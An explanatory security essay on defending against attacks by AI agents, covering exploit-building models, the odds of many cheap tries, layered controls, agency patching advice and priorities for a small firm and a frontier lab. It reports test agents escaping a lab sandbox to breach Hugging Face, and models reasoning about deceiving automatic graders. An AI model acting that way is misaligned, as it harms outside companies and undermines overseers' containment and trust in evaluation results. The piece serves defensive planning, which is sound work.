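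Brackwater should keep its lists, which cost almost nothing and catch old malware and known poisoned packages. Finding no match just shouldn't reassure anyone.

### "Skilled attacks are rare because skilled people are"

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, went to bed, and had a complete working exploit by morning. Mythos Preview also turned a set of Firefox flaws into exploits 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

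Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". The claim about expertise is a little too strong, because experts built the disposable test machines and the checks that the model relied on. But once someone has built such a set-up, others can copy it.

AI providers can still refuse harmful requests and close accounts, which keeps some people away from the best models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects capable open-weight models to lower the barrier further. Judging by Irregular's evasion scores, the ability to avoid detection may stay scarce for longer.

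### Friction controls and hard barriers

The rules that fail all rely on friction, which stops attackers only if they run out of effort, and an agent can easily keep trying. Anthropic's examples are extra machines to pass through, rate limits, unusual ports and login codes sent by text message. It prefers controls that hold against unlimited patience, such as credentials locked into hardware, expiring tokens, and the absence of a network route.

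The line between defenses that fail and those that hold is less sharp than it looks in these lists. If Brackwater allows ten guesses an hour at a fixed four-digit PIN, an agent can try every combination in six weeks. With six digits, that would take more than eleven years, which makes the same rate limit a fairly hard barrier. An expiring token stops an intruder only after they lose access to the machine that renews it.

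Hard barriers can also have flaws, and agents can search for them. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart, even though it was written in a language designed to prevent such flaws. The model could not turn the flaw into a working escape.

### What 5,000 tries can do

Suppose each possible path into a company works with probability 0.001, independently of the others. If an attacker tries *n* paths, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table uses the earlier figures of six minutes and $1.10 per try.

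| Tries | Chance of success | Time for one person | Cost with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6 minutes | $1.10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 hours | $110 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100 hours | $1,100 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 500 hours | $5,500 |

A person would probably stop in the second or third row, while a hundred agents could finish the last row in five hours. If the company made each path ten times harder, 5,000 tries would still have a 39% chance of at least one success.

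Searching this way already finds flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because they share causes. Repeating an attempt adds little if the first would have succeeded anyway or if none can succeed. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts to trigger each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it succeeded every time on seven. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks, by contrast, stayed unsolved through many attempts.

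In an extreme case, every try against one company in a thousand succeeds, and every try against the rest fails. The average chance per try is still 0.001, but 5,000 tries against one random company now succeed only 0.1% of the time, while one try at each of 5,000 companies succeeds at least once about 99% of the time. So the more that tries against the same company tend to succeed or fail together, the more an attacker gains by spreading them across many companies.

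Agents also learn from failures and share what they find, so their later tries improve. Defenders can learn from those failures too. Suppose each failed try in the original example carries a 1% chance that Brackwater notices and shuts the intruder out for good. The intruder's chance of ever getting in then falls from near certainty to about 9%. Friction is therefore still worth having if someone is watching, because it forces the intruder to do more that can be detected.

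### When layers multiply and when they only add up

Suppose Brackwater puts three controls between a hostile dataset and its model weights, and each fails to stop one attack in 100. If the failures are independent and every attack has to pass all three controls, one attack in a million gets through.

| The three controls | Chance per try | Chance after 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
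| Two share a flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| All three share a flaw | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |

The shared flaw is often an administrator account. If one engineer's login can change the network rules, the cluster's admission rules and the alarms, anyone who steals it can get past all three. In OpenAI's case, the flaw was a shared service, the registry, which by Horatau's count broke three parts of the isolation.

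OpenAI's argument that an attacker must get past several independent controls simultaneously holds only if a failure at the second control sends the attacker back to the start. An intruder who keeps a foothold after passing the first control can work on the second for as long as necessary. In the example, getting past all three would then take about 300 tries on average instead of a million, and cost $330 instead of $1.1 million. Brackwater can make the tries needed at each control multiply rather than add up by removing footholds quickly, for instance by starting a fresh worker for every dataset.

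### What still holds

Least privilege, isolation and strong authentication do not depend on the attacker giving up. OpenAI concludes that they "remain as vital as ever", though no company should assume that any one control is fully robust.

Least privilege, which means giving each program and person only the access they need, reduces what an attacker gains from a successful attempt. Isolation reduces the number of paths an attacker can try, and an attack can't succeed through a path that doesn't exist.

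Strong authentication makes guessing hopeless. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find it. Guessing would remain infeasible however cheap agents became. The attacker has to steal the key or find a flaw in the system that checks it, so the other two principles are still necessary.

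### Ordinary failures at a new price

Horatau treats the July incident as an operational failure and thinks most mid-size companies would recognise the same mistakes in their own systems. Horatau argues that almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability of the model was also a property of the environment it ran in. The SANS Internet Storm Center diary similarly describes the techniques as mundane and only the autonomy as new, and argues that AI changes the economics of attacks without "rewriting their physics".

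The diary partly relies on the outdated figure that the strongest models solve only about 10 to 20% of exploitation tasks. In OpenAI's evaluations, models have solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once, though over many attempts and probably with some cheating.

Hugging Face, the victim, accepts that the weaknesses were ordinary. In a passage that Willison quotes, it concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Kennedy also sees basic failures in how the laboratories set up their exercises, but adds that a conventional sandbox is no longer enough when the program inside can inspect it for weaknesses.

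The two sides mostly agree about what a company should fix but differ over what it can leave unfixed. Suppose a company has 50 minor weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of giving an intruder useful access. People with time to investigate only five have about a 5% chance of success, while agents that investigate all 50 have about a 40% chance. The company could reasonably accept a 5% risk but should not accept a 40% risk. Horatau is right about the remedies, and calling the failures ordinary is misleading only if it suggests that they are no more urgent than before.

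Carlini and colleagues think that AI will favour defenders in the long run, but that computer security will eventually need to be rebuilt from the ground up. They may be right, but their prediction gives companies little they can act on now.

### What governments and laboratories advise

Official advice has been closer to Horatau's view. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US listed five actions that they called "not new, but [...] now urgent": exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with outdated systems, tightening access, and preparing for incidents.

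The agencies agree that attackers may now find and exploit flaws faster, but they differ on the details. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that this may now take hours instead of months, while *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says it used to take days. Patching deadlines also differ. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports the UK's advice, and CyberScoop reports the American deadline.

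| Guidance | How fast to patch | What may wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Within 24 hours of an exploit, if the system faces the internet | Other flaws, for days |
| UK's NCSC | At once, if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw | Safety-critical systems, as exceptions to updating by default |
| CISA | Within three days, if a flaw meets all four criteria | Lower-risk flaws |
| Five Eyes agencies | Faster than now, with no fixed deadline | Not specified |

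CISA's directive also requires agencies to check whether intruders have already used the most serious flaws. This is useful because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days from 10 June, to start meeting the deadlines.

Patching gets a lot of attention in this advice, perhaps too much. Faster patching would probably have prevented the database theft of May 2026, which began with a published flaw. It would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents exploited the company's own configuration and then used valid credentials. The UK's NCSC says patching alone is not enough, and recommends safer software design and separate workstations for administrators. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC also wants larger organisations to check that their suppliers are ready.

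New Zealand lists replacing inadequate systems as a short-term task. That will be hard for hospitals and factories, whose machines may run for years on software that only the manufacturer can change. Until they can replace those machines, isolating them is the more realistic protection.

### Testing with the defender's own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both advise companies to attack their own systems with AI agents. Anthropic suggests starting an agent outside the company, with no credentials or source code, and letting it look for a way in. OpenAI wants agents to keep trying to break a system's security invariants, the conditions that should always be true. At Brackwater, one invariant might be that no worker can open a connection to anything except its storage.

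Continuous testing helps because systems change. Suppose an engineer opens an unsafe route by mistake, and each test has a 50% chance of finding it. The route would stay open for about 18 months on average with yearly tests, but only about ten days with weekly tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical success on the AI Security Institute's hardest range cost $168. At that price, a year of weekly tests would cost about $8,700, not counting the time to fix what they find. A simple script can check many invariants for almost nothing, so the testing agent should concentrate on routes that nobody has thought of.

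Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, reports that the UK government already uses the latest models to find flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months". According to Digital Watch, the UK's NCSC warns of risks including leaked information, access to live systems and excessive permissions for the model. It recommends starting with systems exposed to the internet and having both AI and people check the results.

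A testing agent is an attack agent that works for the defender, and the one at OpenAI attacked another company. Brackwater should therefore enforce each test's limits with network rules instead of written instructions. It should also run tests on a copy of its systems that contains fake customer data, then check separately that the live settings match the copy.

### An order for a small team

Brackwater has perhaps two engineers who can spend part of their week on security. They should start where a day's work removes the most attack paths that start at systems outsiders can reach. The costs below are rough estimates for a company of forty people.

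| Order | Work | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the deployment tool away from the workers and delete forgotten secrets | 2 days | Wastes some computing capacity |
| 2 | Give staff security keys and turn on automatic updates | 2 days and $2,400 | An update occasionally breaks something |
| 3 | Take credentials away from jobs that test outsiders' code, and replace permanent keys | 1–2 weeks | Some programs stop working until engineers adapt them |
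| 4 | Add canary credentials and let the on-call engineer cut connections | 3 days | Someone gets woken at night |
| 5 | Open each dataset in a fresh, isolated machine | 2–4 weeks | Jobs take slightly longer |
| 6 | Run a weekly attack test | $170 and half a day each week | Repairs compete with other work |

Moving the deployment tool comes first because an intruder on the worker could then reach only two other points instead of nine. Anthropic calls automatic updates the single most effective action for organisations without security staff. That is probably right for a small office, but Brackwater opens files from strangers, and an update can't fix a worker that holds too many keys. The canaries come before the isolated machines because they take only three days and give some warning while the larger job is under way.

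Anthropic also advises small organisations to use managed services instead of running their own databases and login systems. This saves a lot of patching, and Brackwater should do it where it can. Brackwater would still have to set the permissions itself, and a flaw at the provider could affect all its customers at once.

Full zero trust and confidential computing are good ideas that can wait. Full zero trust, in which every service checks every request as if it came from the internet, is a multi-year project even by Anthropic's estimate. Confidential computing would protect the weights from an intruder on the machine, but it would not limit the worker's access to the rest of the company.

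### An order for a frontier laboratory

A frontier laboratory has far more money, but foreign governments may try to steal its weights, and it runs thousands of highly capable agents with their safeguards switched off. It has to plan for outside intruders and for agents escaping from its own tests.

A lab should first make sure that it can stop any run, and that the people on duty have permission to do so. False alarms will interrupt some experiments, but that is far less harmful than another incident like the one in July. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by model, task or type of work. It estimates that its current system for monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But as with the alert in June, the earlier warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

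The next step is to close the indirect routes out of the sandboxes. OpenAI plans two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Different accounts should control the two layers, so that an attacker who compromises one account can't disable both. The laboratory should then move its weights, signing keys and administration systems out of reach of research workloads, and require two people to approve any copy of the weights. These changes will slow researchers down, and some will ask for exceptions.

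Monitoring the models' reasoning comes after these barriers because it covers only the laboratory's own agents, not an outsider's. It is useful for the laboratory's own agents, since OpenAI found that its models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automatic graders.

Continuous attack tests should also wait until containment is in place, because a capable test agent could escape. Laboratories have an unusual advantage in this testing, because they can test their defences with a new model before anyone outside can use it.

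The laboratory can take two easier measures immediately. It can remove impossible tasks from its tests, and it can use the more careful instructions and scaffolding that reduced attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's experiments. Both make an escape less likely, but the laboratory should not count them as layers of defense, because Kennedy's warning that "system prompts do not constitute security boundaries" applies to both.

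Internet access is the hardest trade-off. Some research needs live web pages, and OpenAI still allows this case by case for its lower-risk workloads. Each exception adds a path an agent may find, so it should have a named owner and expire automatically when the experiment ends.
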